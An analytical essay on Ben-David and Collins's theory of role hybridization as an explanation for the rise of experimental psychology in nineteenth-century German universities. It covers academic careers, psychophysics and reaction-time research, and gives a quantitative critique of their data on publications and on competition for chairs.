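# Role Hybridization and the Founding of Experimental Psychology

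## How did German universities work, and what was psychology before it had laboratories?

In the sociology of science, role hybridization occurs when people create a new professional role by applying the methods of their old field to the subject matter of a new one. Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins introduced the term in 1966 in *Social Factors in the Origins of a New Science*. Their case was experimental psychology, the study of the mind by experiment and measurement, which developed in German universities in the second half of the nineteenth century.

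Wilhelm Wundt, who opened the first continuously operating psychology laboratory at Leipzig in 1879, was a physician who held a chair of philosophy. The historian Mitchell Ash, in *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980), calls him "a physiologist turned philosopher". Germany had no psychology departments in 1879, where a modern reader would first look for such a laboratory, and "philosophy" covered much more in a German university than it does in most universities now.

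### The academic ladder

Each German state ran its own universities, which were both state institutions and self-governing bodies of scholars. Friedrich Paulsen, a philosophy professor at Berlin who was fond of the system, described it in *The German Universities and University Study* (1906). He set out the rules of about 1900, so the details may not hold for 1860. But according to him, the way of filling chairs had developed fairly uniformly over the nineteenth century.

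A scholar began with the doctorate. Clark (1992), in *On the Ironic Specimen of the Doctor of Philosophy*, traces the Doctor of Philosophy to the German lands of the early modern period and treats the figure as a symbol of the shift from handing down knowledge to doing research. In Germany, a scholar with a doctorate still needed a second qualification, the habilitation, to gain the right to teach. According to *Present Organisation of the German Universities*, a survey from the early twentieth century, a candidate could not apply until two or three years after the normal end of his studies. He had to submit a scientific essay, give a specimen lecture before the faculty, and then pass an oral examination by its members in his subject. Medical faculties also required proof that he had qualified as a physician.

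The successful candidate became a Privatdozent, a lecturer with the right to teach but without a post. The state paid him no salary and assigned him no duties. He lived on fees from the students who chose his lectures, on family money, or on both. In *The Modern Organization of the Universities and Their Place in Public Life*, the second part of his book, Paulsen reports critics' complaint that students had good reason to pay for the lectures of the professors who would examine them, and that few cared to pay again to hear a Privatdozent on the same subject.

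Extraordinary professors ranked above Privatdozenten, though their position was more modest than the English title suggests. Some drew a salary, and they often covered subjects for which the university had no full professorship. Others had the title but no salary, because the ministry used it to recognize a successful Privatdozent when it had no paid position to offer him. Neither kind took part in running the faculty.

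That power belonged to the full or "ordinary" professors, who held the chairs. They elected the dean of the faculty and the rector of the university, admitted new Privatdozenten and proposed candidates for vacant chairs. They were also paid more. Under the Prussian scale of 1897, a full professor started at 4,000 marks a year and an extraordinary professor at 2,000. Student fees added from a few hundred marks to many thousands, with the largest sums in the big law and medical faculties. A chair was in effect a post for life. Prussia set no age limit, and a professor who stopped lecturing kept his salary, so a chair came free only when its holder died, moved or chose to step down.

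Nobody openly applied for a chair. When one fell vacant, the faculty sent the ministry of education a list, usually of three names, and the state then made an offer, known as a "call". The ministry could ignore the list. According to figures Paulsen took from a newspaper report, the government made 102 of 311 theology appointments between 1817 and 1900 without the faculty's recommendation or against it. It did the same for 86 of 432 appointments in law and 134 of 612 in medicine, about a fifth in each. Paulsen gives no count for the philosophical faculty. The faculty generally had no right to nominate anyone for the first appointment to a newly created chair.

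Calls also affected professors' salaries. Until 1897 each Prussian professor negotiated his own, and an offer from another university was his best argument. The German states competed for scholars, and a professor driven out by one state could usually find a chair in another.

### The four faculties

German universities traditionally had four faculties. Theology, law and medicine trained students for professions. The fourth, the philosophical faculty, grew out of the medieval arts faculty, which mainly prepared students for the other three. Students in the medieval arts course already studied psychology, together with metaphysics.

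By the nineteenth century the philosophical faculty had become the home of research. Merz (1906) contrasts the other three faculties, which had practical ends, with the philosophical faculty, which embraced all studies aimed at establishing truth. Its members included mathematicians, physicists, chemists, historians and philologists (scholars of languages and texts) as well as philosophers. Among them were the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss at Göttingen, the chemist Justus Liebig, who built his laboratory at Giessen, and the historian Leopold von Ranke at Berlin. The Berlin faculty began with twelve full professorships and had more than fifty by the time Paulsen wrote. Tübingen moved its natural scientists into a separate faculty in 1863 and Strassburg later did the same, but most universities kept them in the philosophical faculty.

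A professor of philosophy usually belonged to the same faculty as physicists and chemists. The full professors of the faculty made the nominations for its chairs, so physicists and chemists had a say in who got a philosophy chair. The state commissioned the holder of a chair to teach a definite subject, but according to *Present Organisation of the German Universities* he could lecture on anything within the scope of his faculty and decide how to treat it. A philosopher could therefore give a course on psychology without anyone's permission.

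Physiology belonged to the medical faculty, so a physiologist who took a philosophy chair changed faculties. Professors had often done this in the eighteenth century, moving from poorly paid chairs in philosophy to better-paid ones in theology, law or medicine. Specialization later made such moves rare, and Paulsen could hardly believe that they had once been ordinary. Wundt moved in the opposite direction, from medicine to philosophy, after such changes had become rare.

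### Philosophy and physiology around 1860

Philosophy was the leading subject in the German universities at the start of the nineteenth century. Immanuel Kant had argued that the mind itself supplies the basic forms in which people experience the world, and that reason cannot give knowledge of things beyond that experience. Johann Gottlieb Fichte, Friedrich Schelling and Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel went beyond this limit. They held that reality is entirely rational, so a philosopher could work out the general structure of nature and history by reasoning, ahead of observation. This approach, known as "speculative philosophy", had state support for a time. The Prussian ministry of education favoured Hegel, who was the foremost teacher at Berlin for more than a decade. Speculative philosophy was also influential in medicine, where professors explained life and disease from general principles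 of nature.

Speculative philosophy collapsed as the natural sciences grew. Their results owed nothing to its systems and often contradicted them. Paulsen writes that the whole approach fell into contempt and that philosophy was distrusted for more than a generation. He dates the turn to the 1820s, which seems early, since Hegel was then at the height of his influence in Berlin. Perhaps scientists and physicians gave up on speculation well before students of philosophy did. By 1860, a philosopher who claimed to deduce facts about nature could expect ridicule from the scientists in his own faculty.

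Psychology was a branch of this philosophy. Its teachers asked what the soul is, what faculties it has and how ideas combine, and they answered by argument and introspection. Kant had doubted that the study of inner experience could become a proper science, because he did not see how to apply mathematics to it. Johann Friedrich Herbart, who later held Kant's old chair at Königsberg, disagreed and wrote equations for how ideas strengthen and suppress one another. But he did not think one could experiment on the mind, and his equations contained quantities that nobody had measured.

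Physiology, the study of how living bodies work, grew in importance over the same decades. Its central figure was Johannes Müller at Berlin, whose school included Emil du Bois-Reymond, Hermann von Helmholtz and Rudolf Virchow. Paulsen credits Müller and his school with replacing speculation with strictly scientific explanation in the study of life. Merz counts Müller and the Leipzig anatomist Ernst Heinrich Weber among the people who raised German science to the level of French science. By 1860 physiologists were using instruments, and often freshly killed frogs, to study the electrical behaviour of nerves and muscles, blood circulation, digestion and the sense organs. Ash names physiology and chemistry as the two sciences that led German laboratory research.

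When physiologists studied the sense organs, they took up questions that philosophers had regarded as their own. An experimenter can watch a frog's muscle twitch, but has to ask people what they feel to find out how finely they can distinguish pressures on the skin.

### Measuring sensation

Weber did this systematically. In a handbook article of 1846 on touch he examined the smallest differences that people can detect between two weights, two lines or two tones. The smallest detectable difference, he found, is not a fixed amount. It is a roughly constant fraction of the thing a person starts from. If R is the size of the first stimulus and ΔR the smallest change that a person notices, then

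ΔR / R = k

where k is a constant for a given kind of judgment. For small lifted weights k is about 0.04. A person can therefore just tell 100 grams from 104, but at 1,000 grams an extra 4 grams makes no noticeable difference and the second weight has to reach 1,040. The example comes from Appalachian State University's *October 22, 1850*, a teaching page that takes its title from the day on which Gustav Theodor Fechner, by his own account, saw what could be built on Weber's result.

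Fechner was a physicist at Leipzig and a lifelong friend of Weber and his brothers. He wanted an exact theory of how mind and body depend on each other, and he named it psychophysics. The question for Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), was how to measure a sensation, which nobody can lay against a ruler. His answer was to count just noticeable differences. He assumed that every such difference adds the same small amount to the sensation, whatever the size of the stimulus. A small step in sensation, dS, then corresponds to a small proportional step in the stimulus:

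dS = c · dR / R

Adding up the steps from the threshold R₀, the weakest stimulus that a person can feel at all, gives

S = c · log(R / R₀)

with the constant c depending on the units and on the kind of logarithm. This is Fechner's law, or the Weber-Fechner law. It means that equal ratios of stimulus produce equal differences of sensation. With lifted weights, going from 100 grams to 200 takes just under 18 noticeable steps of 4 per cent each. Going from 200 to 400 takes the same number, although the second increase is twice as heavy as the first.

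The experiments behind the formula needed care because a person who compares the same two weights many times does not always give the same answer. A threshold is therefore a statistical quantity. By one common definition, two weights are a just noticeable difference apart when people confuse them half the time. The encyclopedia entry *Fechner, Gustav Theodor* describes how he perfected procedures that Weber, the physiologist Karl Vierordt and some astronomers and physicists had already used to measure how accurately people compare stimuli. These procedures were probably more useful to later experimenters than the law.

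The law had two weak points. Weber's fraction is constant only within a certain range, so the logarithm holds only there. The law also assumes that just noticeable steps feel equal. A person notices 4 grams added to 100 as easily as 40 added to 1,000, but it does not follow that the two additions feel equally large. Fechner was still defending himself in 1887. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement*, he argued that all measurement, including that of sensations, rests on the principle that magnitudes someone judges equal may be added together. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks mental measurement is absurd from the start, but a weaker one to a critic who accepts the principle and doubts that people judge just noticeable steps to be equal.

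### Timing nerves and thoughts

Researchers could also measure time, whose unit was not in dispute. Johannes Müller had thought that nobody would ever measure the speed of a nerve signal. In 1850 Helmholtz, his former student and until recently a Prussian army doctor, measured it in the frog. He adapted the French physicist Claude Pouillet's method for timing very short events. Fast electrical timers were then used mainly in artillery research. A timing current started when Helmholtz stimulated the nerve and stopped when the muscle contracted and broke the circuit. The swing of a magnetic needle showed how long the current had flowed. He stimulated the nerve first near the muscle and then farther away. The muscle itself took the same time to contract each time, so any extra delay was the time the signal needed to travel the extra length of nerve. The signal's speed was roughly 30 metres per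 second, which is slower than sound.

A person's response to a signal therefore takes measurable time, and travel along the nerves takes up only part of it. Franciscus Donders, a professor at Utrecht in the Netherlands, set out to measure the rest. Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes the experiments he and his student De Jaager carried out in the 1860s. In the simplest task, which Donders labelled *a*, a person knows what signal will come and makes one fixed response. In task *b*, there are several signals, each with its own response. Task *c* also has several signals, but the person responds to only one of them.

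Donders then subtracted the time for one task from the time for another. Task *c* requires everything that *a* does, plus identifying the signal. Task *b* also requires choosing between responses. According to a Hanover College teaching slide, *c* minus *a* gives the time for identification and *b* minus *c* the time for selection. With invented figures, if tasks *a*, *c* and *b* took 200, 240 and 300 milliseconds, identification would take 40 milliseconds and selection 60. The method works only if the added mental step leaves the others unchanged. Even *c* minus *a* is open to doubt as a measure of identification time, because in task *c* the person still has to decide whether to respond.

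In one version, in 1865, Donders had one person shout a syllable such as "ki" and another repeat it as fast as he could. The second person sometimes knew beforehand which syllable was coming and sometimes did not. According to First Sounds' *Ki! Ki!*, an instrument recorded both shouts as traces, and Donders counted the vibrations of a tuning fork between them to time the reply. The German version of the results, Donders's *The speed of mental processes*, appeared in 1868 in a journal of anatomy, physiology and scientific medicine.

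## What did Ben-David and Collins claim, and on what evidence?

By 1868 researchers could measure thresholds and reaction times, but this was not yet anyone's job. In a 1966 paper in the *American Sociological Review*, Ben-David and Collins asked how this work, which anatomists, physicists and physiologists did on the side, became a profession, and why this happened in Germany. *Logos* later published a Russian translation, *Социальные факторы при возникновении новой науки* (Бен-Дэвид and Коллинз, 2002).

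Joseph Ben-David (1920–1986) was a sociologist from Győr, Hungary, who moved to Jerusalem in 1941 and taught at the Hebrew University from 1950 until his death. He also taught at the University of Chicago from 1968. His best-known books are *The Scientist's Role in Society* and *Centers of Learning*. The paper draws partly on a master's thesis that Randall Collins finished at Berkeley in 1965.

### Why good ideas were not enough

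Ben-David and Collins started from a pattern that Derek de Solla Price had described in *Little Science, Big Science*. The output of a science tends to follow an S-shaped curve, whether one counts publications, discoveries or researchers. It fluctuates for a long time without steady growth, then growth accelerates sharply and eventually slows as the field approaches a ceiling.

If ideas simply gave rise to more ideas, Ben-David and Collins argued, growth should accelerate from the first good idea onward. The long flat beginning does not fit this, so either most ideas are barren or ideas need people to pass them on and use them. They accepted both possibilities but thought that historians had relied almost entirely on the first. Historians tend to conclude that something was wrong with an idea that led nowhere and to look for hidden merits in an unpromising idea that flourished, and such faults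 and merits are easy to find in hindsight.

Ben-David and Collins focused on the people involved. They claimed that the ideas a new discipline needs are usually available for a long time and in several places, but only a few of these beginnings lead to anything. Steady growth, they argued, starts only when people see an idea as a way to a new identity and, above all, a new occupation, as well as valuing its intellectual content. They also thought that one could find out when this happens, and that the answer could become the basis of a predictive theory.

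On this view, the new role is what needs explaining. In sociology, a role is a recognized position together with the conduct people expect of whoever holds it. "Professor of chemistry" and "gentleman who is curious about the mind" are both roles, but only the professor has a post that someone else will fill after him. Ben-David and Collins compared ideas that nobody works on full time to souls wandering in limbo, waiting for a body, and ideas that belong to a scientific role to genes, which pass reliably from one generation to the next.

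### Counting publications

Their evidence for the curve in psychology was a count of publications in the bibliography of James Mark Baldwin's *Dictionary of Philosophy and Psychology* (1905). The bibliography contains mainly books, review articles and works on theory and method, so the count leaves out most reports of single experiments. Ben-David and Collins saw this as an advantage. They wanted to measure interest in scientific psychology as a field, and many early experiments had not seemed important to psychology at the time. The Russian translation gives these numbers:

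| Decade | Germany | France | Britain | United States | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1806 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1807–1816 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1817–1826 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1827–1836 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1837–1846 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| 1847–1856 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 1857–1866 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| 1867–1876 | 38 | 11 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 69 |
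| 1877–1886 | 57 | 22 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 117 |
| 1887–1896 | 84 | 50 | 13 | 78 | 21 | 246 |

Ben-David and Collins dated the acceleration to about 1870 and the start of rapid growth to about 1890. Germany leads in every decade from 1827 on. In the last decade it has 84 of the 246 publications, against 78 for the United States, 50 for France and 13 for Britain. They set aside the American jump from 9 publications in the previous decade because they wanted to explain where the field began, and they thought its spread to other countries might have different causes.

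The totals look less like an S-curve than the argument requires. Suppose that the field had simply grown by the same proportion every decade, so that

N(t) = N₀ · gᵗ

where N₀ is the count in the first decade, t is the number of decades since then and g is the growth factor. Going from 2 publications to 246 in nine steps requires g = 123^(1/9), or about 1.7. Constant growth of about 70 per cent a decade would have produced 2, 3, 6, 10, 17, 29, 49, 84, 144 and 246 publications. The real series is 2, 3, 4, 9, 18, 24, 34, 69, 117 and 246. It falls behind around the middle of the century and then catches up, but constant growth describes most of it fairly well. Constant proportional growth always looks flat at first, because 70 per cent of a very small number is a very small number. A flat beginning is therefore weak evidence that ideas lay unused for want of people.

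The German column has a clearer break, going from 11 to 15 to 16 and then jumping to 38 in 1867–1876. Something does seem to have changed in Germany around 1870. The date is awkward for Ben-David and Collins, who wanted to show that a new professional identity can come before a rise in output and help cause it. Wundt got his Leipzig chair in 1875 and opened his laboratory in 1879, so most of the jump came before he had a school of pupils. But the counts are too small to say much about whether the new identity or the rise in output came first.

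France was Germany's most serious rival, and Ben-David and Collins used other measures to show that French work was isolated. Annual publications in German on all kinds of psychology rose from about 760 in 1896–1900 to about 1,500 in 1906–1910, while those in French fell from about 700 to under 500. French work also attracted few references. In George Ladd's American textbook *Elements of Physiological Psychology* (1887), 70 per cent of the references were to German works and about 7 per cent to French ones, although France had produced nearly a fifth of the publications in Baldwin's list for 1877–1886. However, an American textbook is evidence only of what Americans read, and by then many of them had reason to read German.

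Their figures on journals are less convincing. Of the psychology journals founded in France between 1850 and 1950, 70 per cent had closed by the end of the period, compared with about half in Germany and the United States. Ben-David and Collins took this as a sign of French weakness. But only 21 per cent had closed in Britain, so by the same reasoning British psychology would have been the strongest of the four.

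### From a blocked career to a new role

Ben-David and Collins's explanation begins with the academic job market. They took a scientist's success to mean recognition, a chair at a fairly early age and the chance to make an outstanding contribution. When a field fills up with researchers and the number of posts stays the same, many capable people cannot expect to get a chair.

Some of them will look for a neighbouring field where fewer people compete for each post. They lose standing if the new field ranks below their old one. For Ben-David and Collins, a field's standing depends on both its social prestige and whether a scientist thinks it can make progress by his own intellectual standards. Someone trained to experiment may doubt that a field based on argument can make such progress.

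A scientist who moves anyway has a new post but still compares himself with the people in his old field. Sociologists call this role conflict. They had mostly studied it in people who stay put, such as someone whose superiors and clients expect incompatible things, or someone who holds two positions at once. Ben-David and Collins added the conflict that comes from moving between positions. The newcomer can end this conflict by adopting the views and habits of his new colleagues and ceasing to identify with the old ones, but he has a good reason not to if his old field has higher status.

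His other way out is to innovate, which Ben-David and Collins called role hybridization. He brings his old methods with him and presents the result as a different kind of work from his colleagues'. In psychology, this meant applying the methods of physiology to philosophical questions about the mind. A person who did this could hold a philosophy post and still regard himself as a scientist.

One such person is rarely enough to start a discipline without followers, and Ben-David and Collins argued that the same conditions supply them. Others who move into the less respected field also want to raise their standing, and so have a motive to join. Young members of that field may borrow the new methods to gain recognition, while staying where posts are easier to get. Students who have not yet chosen a subject may also find the combination attractive if they know which fields have prestige and which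 have vacancies.

The theory depends heavily on these other recruits. Ben-David and Collins named five men as the founders of experimental psychology, but only Wundt had been a physiologist. The other four were philosophers who took up empirical methods, so the part of the theory about moving from one field to another applies directly only to Wundt.

Ben-David and Collins wrote that not everyone in this position would be willing or able to create a new role, and that nobody could say in advance who would. They did claim that a field has a better chance of fundamental innovation if it receives people from a more respected field than if it receives nobody, or people from a less respected one.

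### The three conditions

For psychology, Ben-David and Collins reduced all this to three conditions:

- Philosophers and physiologists had to hold academic posts and not work as amateurs.
- Philosophy had to offer better chances of a post than physiology.
- Philosophy had to have lower academic standing than physiology.

The argument depends on each condition. People who can make a reputation outside the universities do not need to compete for chairs, so crowding does not push them to change fields. If philosophy is as crowded as physiology, a physiologist gains nothing by moving. And if philosophy's standing is equal to or higher than physiology's, he can become an ordinary philosopher without pressure to bring his laboratory methods.

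By their account, Germany met all three conditions. France had the academic posts, but philosophy there offered only slightly better chances, and prestige attached to individuals more than to disciplines. Britain resembled France except that amateurs were more important. The United States before 1880 hardly had an academic system in which the conditions could arise.

Whatever the facts about each country, the comparison cannot show that all three conditions were necessary. Germany is the only positive case among the four, and each of the other countries lacked, or only weakly met, more than one condition. To test whether philosophy's low standing mattered, for instance, Ben-David and Collins would have needed a country where philosophy posts were easy to get and philosophers were highly respected, to see whether experimental psychology failed to appear there. They had no such case. They gave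 a plausible reason for each condition, and their comparison is consistent with those reasons.

They also distinguished role hybridization from idea hybridization, in which someone combines ideas from two fields but creates no new professional role and leaves no line of successors. Their examples of idea hybridization included René Descartes, who studied the mind from a physiological standpoint in the seventeenth century, and the British associationists, from John Locke and David Hartley to Alexander Bain, who explained thought by the way ideas become linked. They also included Herbart, the philosopher Hermann Lotze, Francis Galton in England, Théodule Ribot and Alfred Binet in France, and William James in the United States. According to Ben-David and Collins, Galton, Ribot and Binet added a new interest to the old role of the broadly educated intellectual, while James in the end preferred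 to be a philosopher.

### Where the theory came from

Ben-David had already studied innovation in medicine. The 1966 paper cites his *Roles and Innovations in Medicine* (1960) where it defines role hybridization, and the paper's first examples, Freud's psychoanalysis and Pasteur's bacteriology, are from medicine. In psychology, Ben-David and Collins could compare several countries and count posts.

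The part about crowding draws heavily on Awraham Zloczower's master's thesis on German physiology, written at the Hebrew University. Ben-David and Collins date the thesis to 1960, but the catalogued version is *Career opportunities and the growth of scientific discovery in 19th century Germany* (Zloczower 1966). They took from it the observation that German universities created many of their physiology chairs within a few years and gave them to men of about the same age, who kept them for decades, so younger physiologists had to wait. For their picture of the French elite, Ben-David and Collins rely on a 1962 article on university systems by Ben-David and Zloczower.

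Zloczower's thesis suggested a reason for Wundt's move to philosophy that would apply to a whole generation of physiologists. Without it, one could explain the move by Wundt's own interests.

### How they chose the psychologists

To find out where the new role began, Ben-David and Collins needed a list of the people who held it, so they took names from five textbooks on the history of psychology. One was German, one French, one British and two American, one of them Edwin Boring's *A History of Experimental Psychology*. They counted Austria and the German-speaking universities of Switzerland and Central Europe as part of Germany, and French-speaking Switzerland and Belgium as part of France. They left out Russia because its contribution to the literature had been small until recently and because Ivan Pavlov and its other great innovators were physiologists.

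Ben-David and Collins counted a person as a scientific psychologist only if he met three criteria. He had to do empirical work in psychology, which ruled out philosophers such as Herbart who wrote about the mind without experimenting. He could not have another clear scientific identity, which ruled out physiologists and psychiatrists. And he had to belong to an active group of psychologists.

To test whether someone belonged to a group, Ben-David and Collins looked at who had taught whom. They counted as a person's pupils those who had studied with him or worked as his assistant. A forerunner had no pupils who became psychologists. A founder had such pupils but had not himself been taught by a psychologist. A follower had been taught by a psychologist. They admitted that these strict criteria would miss some influence, since people also learn from books and letters.

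Ben-David and Collins listed 32 names for Germany, 9 for Britain, 10 for France and 37 for the United States. Five on the German list were founders: Wundt, Franz Brentano, Carl Stumpf, Georg Elias Müller and Hermann Ebbinghaus. (In the Russian translation, the charts for Germany, Britain and France each have one more name than the number given in the text.) The German and American lists stop at 1910 because there were too many later psychologists to include. The British and French lists run to 1940 and are still much shorter.

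Ben-David and Collins then drew the lines from teacher to pupil. Most of the British names led back to Wundt or Müller, so Charles Spearman and his colleagues had not started a separate British line. Nearly all of the first generation of American experimental psychologists had studied with Wundt. The French psychologists were more independent, but their lines were short. Only German psychology had begun with its own teachers and kept producing new ones, so Ben-David and Collins concluded that the conditions they needed to explain were those in Germany.

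This result is hard to dismiss as a product of the sampling, because Ben-David and Collins used a textbook from each country, and a French historian of psychology had no obvious reason to leave out French schools. But textbooks record people whom later psychologists remember, so they are poor sources for experimenters who failed to get a post, changed field again or taught pupils who left no mark. The theory applies to these people too. To judge whether blocked careers drove the change, one would want to know how many physiologists were blocked and what became of those who founded nothing.

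Ben-David and Collins also did not apply their own definition of a founder mechanically. They reported that Ribot, the physiologist Henri Beaunis and the psychiatrist Pierre Janet had not drawn directly on the German psychologists, and that Ribot and Beaunis each had one significant follower and Janet had two. By the definition alone, France might have had three founders. They discounted each for a separate reason: Ribot had made his name by publicizing German work, Beaunis opened his laboratory a decade after the Germans, and Janet remained a practising psychiatrist. These may be good reasons, but they are judgments about originality and commitment, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Without those judgments, the contrast with Germany is one of degree, between founders with many successors and founders with few.

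A scholar can accept the theory and still choose different people to discuss. In *Psychologism*, Kusch (1995) used the heading "Role hybridisation" for his chapter on the rise of the new psychology, as people then called experimental psychology. He discussed the five founders and also Oswald Külpe, who was a follower by the 1966 definition. Ben-David and Collins defined founders as people who had no psychologist as a teacher, so the founders did not necessarily do the most to build the field.

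### Fechner and the circularity objection

Fechner is the hardest case. He published *Elements of Psychophysics* in 1860, when Wundt was still a young lecturer in physiology, and he had a subject, a method and a mathematical law. Ben-David and Collins agreed that he met every requirement for a founder except having a school of followers, so they called him a forerunner. They thought psychophysics would not have grown into experimental psychology without the later university-based movement.

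The objection is that the argument is partly circular. Ben-David and Collins wanted to show that a lasting science needs a new professional role as well as ideas, but they had already defined a founder as someone with successors. It is therefore true by definition that the founders of psychology all started lasting traditions. The definition also excludes anyone who had the ideas but no successors, so nobody on their list of founders could show that a science can begin without a school.

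Fechner also fits much of the mechanism uncomfortably well. He was a scientist who had moved to philosophical questions and applied exact measurement to them. But the crowded job market had no obvious role in that move, since he had already retired from physics. He wanted to support a philosophical system in which mind and matter are two sides of one whole. If he counts as the founder of experimental psychology, the field began with someone the career explanation does not fit.

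Ben-David and Collins have a reasonable answer to part of this. They set out to explain a continuous line of researchers, and they had to define it somehow. An epidemiologist who studies how outbreaks begin can leave out an infection that spread to nobody, as long as she does not treat its absence as a finding about outbreaks. Ben-David and Collins's definition specifies which event they mean by the origin of psychology, but it does not by itself explain why that event occurred in Germany.

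Like Ben-David and Collins, Danziger (1990) places the beginning of experimental psychology in Wundt's laboratory. In *Las Raices Historicas del Laboratorio psicológico*, a chapter of his history of psychological research, he gives the reason that a community of researchers first practised it there as an organized and self-conscious activity, and that this community gave rise to others like it. This supports Ben-David and Collins's definition of the founding but is not independent evidence for their account of its cause, because a historian can accept Wundt's laboratory as the starting point and still think that career pressures played little part in it.

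The better defence is that the theory's three conditions can be tested independently of the definition. Anyone can count the chairs and lecturers in physiology and philosophy, or look for evidence of what scientists thought of philosophers, without first deciding whether Fechner was a founder. If physiology had plenty of vacancies in the 1860s, the explanation would be in doubt, however well the names fit it.

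Fechner's influence remains a problem for the stronger claim that ideas have little effect without a role to support them. Stumpf met him, Müller corresponded with him, and Ebbinghaus seems to have returned to academic life after coming across the *Elements* by chance. By Ben-David and Collins's own account, Fechner helped to win over three of the five founders, at least one of them through a book, even though he had no school. The new role may still explain why these men could make a career of such work and train others to do it, but it does not explain what drew them to the work.

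A fairer test would select people without regard to whether they later succeeded. One could start with everyone who qualified to teach physiology or philosophy in Germany between, say, 1850 and 1880, record what posts they sought and whether they changed fields, and only then check who had pupils. Habinek took a similar approach in a project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. He used university records to trace how a wide cross-section of nineteenth-century German life scientists tried to secure careers, including people a history textbook would have no reason to mention.

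## Was physiology crowded, and was philosophy easier to enter but less respected?

The second condition, that philosophy offered better chances of a post than physiology, is open to a simple check. Ben-David and Collins printed a table of posts in both fields from 1864 to 1938, which they took from Christian von Ferber's statistics on German university teachers. They treated the number of extraordinary professors and Privatdozenten as a sign of competition for chairs. One can therefore divide the two junior ranks by the number of chairs:

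crowding = (extraordinary professors + Privatdozenten) / chairs

In 1864 physiology had 3 extraordinary professors and 9 Privatdozenten for 15 chairs, so the result is 12 / 15, or 0.8. Philosophy had 21 and 23 for 36 chairs, which gives 44 / 36, or about 1.2. The same sum for later years produces this table:

| Year | Physiology: chairs | Physiology: juniors | Juniors per chair | Philosophy: chairs | Philosophy: juniors | Juniors per chair |
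|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1864 | 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 36 | 44 | 1.22 |
| 1873 | 19 | 4 | 0.21 | 40 | 37 | 0.93 |
| 1880 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 43 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 1890 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 44 | 33 | 0.75 |
| 1900 | 20 | 29 | 1.45 | 42 | 39 | 0.93 |
| 1910 | 21 | 36 | 1.71 | 48 | 66 | 1.38 |

(For 1890 the Russian translation prints 66 extraordinary professors of physiology. The total for that year is 33, so the right number must be 6.)

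Philosophy had more juniors per chair than physiology in 1864, 1873, 1880 and 1890. Physiology was the more crowded field only from 1900. In 1873, the year before Wundt took his first philosophy chair, at Zurich, the German system had one Privatdozent in physiology and 21 in philosophy. By this ratio of juniors to chairs, which Ben-David and Collins themselves treat as a sign of competition, Wundt moved into the more crowded field.

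They reached the opposite conclusion partly because they compared 1873 with 1910. Over that period physiology gained only two chairs and philosophy gained eight, while the number of juniors grew much faster in physiology. These figures are correct, but nearly all the growth in physiology's junior ranks came after 1880, the year Ebbinghaus became the last of the five founders to qualify as a lecturer. From 1864 to 1880, the number of chairs grew by a third in physiology, from 15 to 20, and by about a fifth in philosophy, from 36 to 43.

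### Chairs that seldom fell vacant

Ben-David and Collins argued that a Privatdozent needs a vacant chair, and a field can have many chairs but few vacancies. According to the thesis by Zloczower on which they relied, German universities created fifteen chairs of physiology between 1850 and 1864, as most physiology chairs were separating from anatomy. The field then quickly reached its limit of one chair per university, and there were only 19 universities before 1870 and 20 afterwards. Because the first professors were of similar age, someone who qualified in physiology in 1865 could expect few new chairs and, for a long time, few deaths or retirements. Philosophy had about two chairs per university, and if their holders were of mixed ages, some would have come free every few years.

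This is a good argument, and we can estimate how much it matters. Openings include both new chairs and existing chairs that became vacant. If philosophy professors kept their chairs for 30 years on average, the 36 chairs of 1864 would have produced about 11 vacancies by 1873 (36 × 9 / 30 = 10.8). Adding the four new chairs gives about 15 openings for the 44 juniors of 1864, or about three juniors for each opening. Physiology also gained four chairs in these years and had 12 juniors at the start. Even if no physiology professor died, retired or left in those nine years, there were three juniors for each opening, as in philosophy.

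For 1873 to 1880, the same method gives philosophy about 12 openings for 37 juniors, again about three juniors per opening. Physiology had one new chair and four juniors. It was more crowded than philosophy only if no existing chair fell vacant in those seven years, since a single vacancy would have lowered its ratio from four juniors per opening to two.

The 30-year tenure is an assumption, and a shorter tenure in philosophy would support Ben-David and Collins's argument. With a tenure of 20 years, philosophy would have had about 2.2 juniors for each opening in both periods. Physiology would then have needed two vacancies in the first period, or one in the second, to be the easier field to enter. So the professors' ages could have made the two fields about equally hard to enter in the 1860s, when Wundt was waiting for a physiology chair, but could hardly have made philosophy much easier.

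The count of juniors may also miss some competitors for physiology chairs. Physiology had recently separated from anatomy in many places, so anatomists could probably apply too, and a lecturer who taught both subjects may appear in the statistics under either. With only four juniors in physiology in 1873, two or three more rivals would have made the competition considerably greater.

### Few candidates, or discouraged ones?

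Physiology may have had so few juniors in 1873 because there was little hope of getting a chair. Young men who saw that every chair had a healthy occupant might have gone into medical practice or another science, and those already waiting might have given up. Between 1864 and 1873, the number of Privatdozenten fell from nine to one in physiology, but only from 23 to 21 in philosophy. The four new chairs could account for about half of the drop in physiology. Some of the other physiologists may have left the field, as Wundt did soon afterwards.

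Discouragement of this kind is common in labour markets, where counting only people who are looking for work underestimates unemployment if many have stopped looking. But this explanation is awkward for Ben-David and Collins because they had used a large number of juniors as evidence of competition. If a small number is also evidence of competition, the table cannot be evidence against their claim, whatever the numbers are.

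The later figures do not fit very well either with the idea that a shortage of chairs discouraged young physiologists. Physiology had 20 chairs in 1880, 1890 and 1900, so nobody who entered the field in those decades could have counted on new ones. Yet the number of juniors rose from 6 to 13 and then to 29. They may have expected the first generation of professors to retire, or institutes may have had more paid work for assistants. A fixed number of chairs did not keep young physiologists out after 1880, so the claim that it did so earlier would need an explanation.

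Information about individuals could show whether physiology was blocked around 1870 or merely small. If it was blocked, men who qualified after about 1860 should have waited longer between habilitation and a first chair, and an unusual number should have left without one. If it was merely small, the few who qualified should have got chairs at the normal age. A table of posts in selected years doesn't show either pattern.

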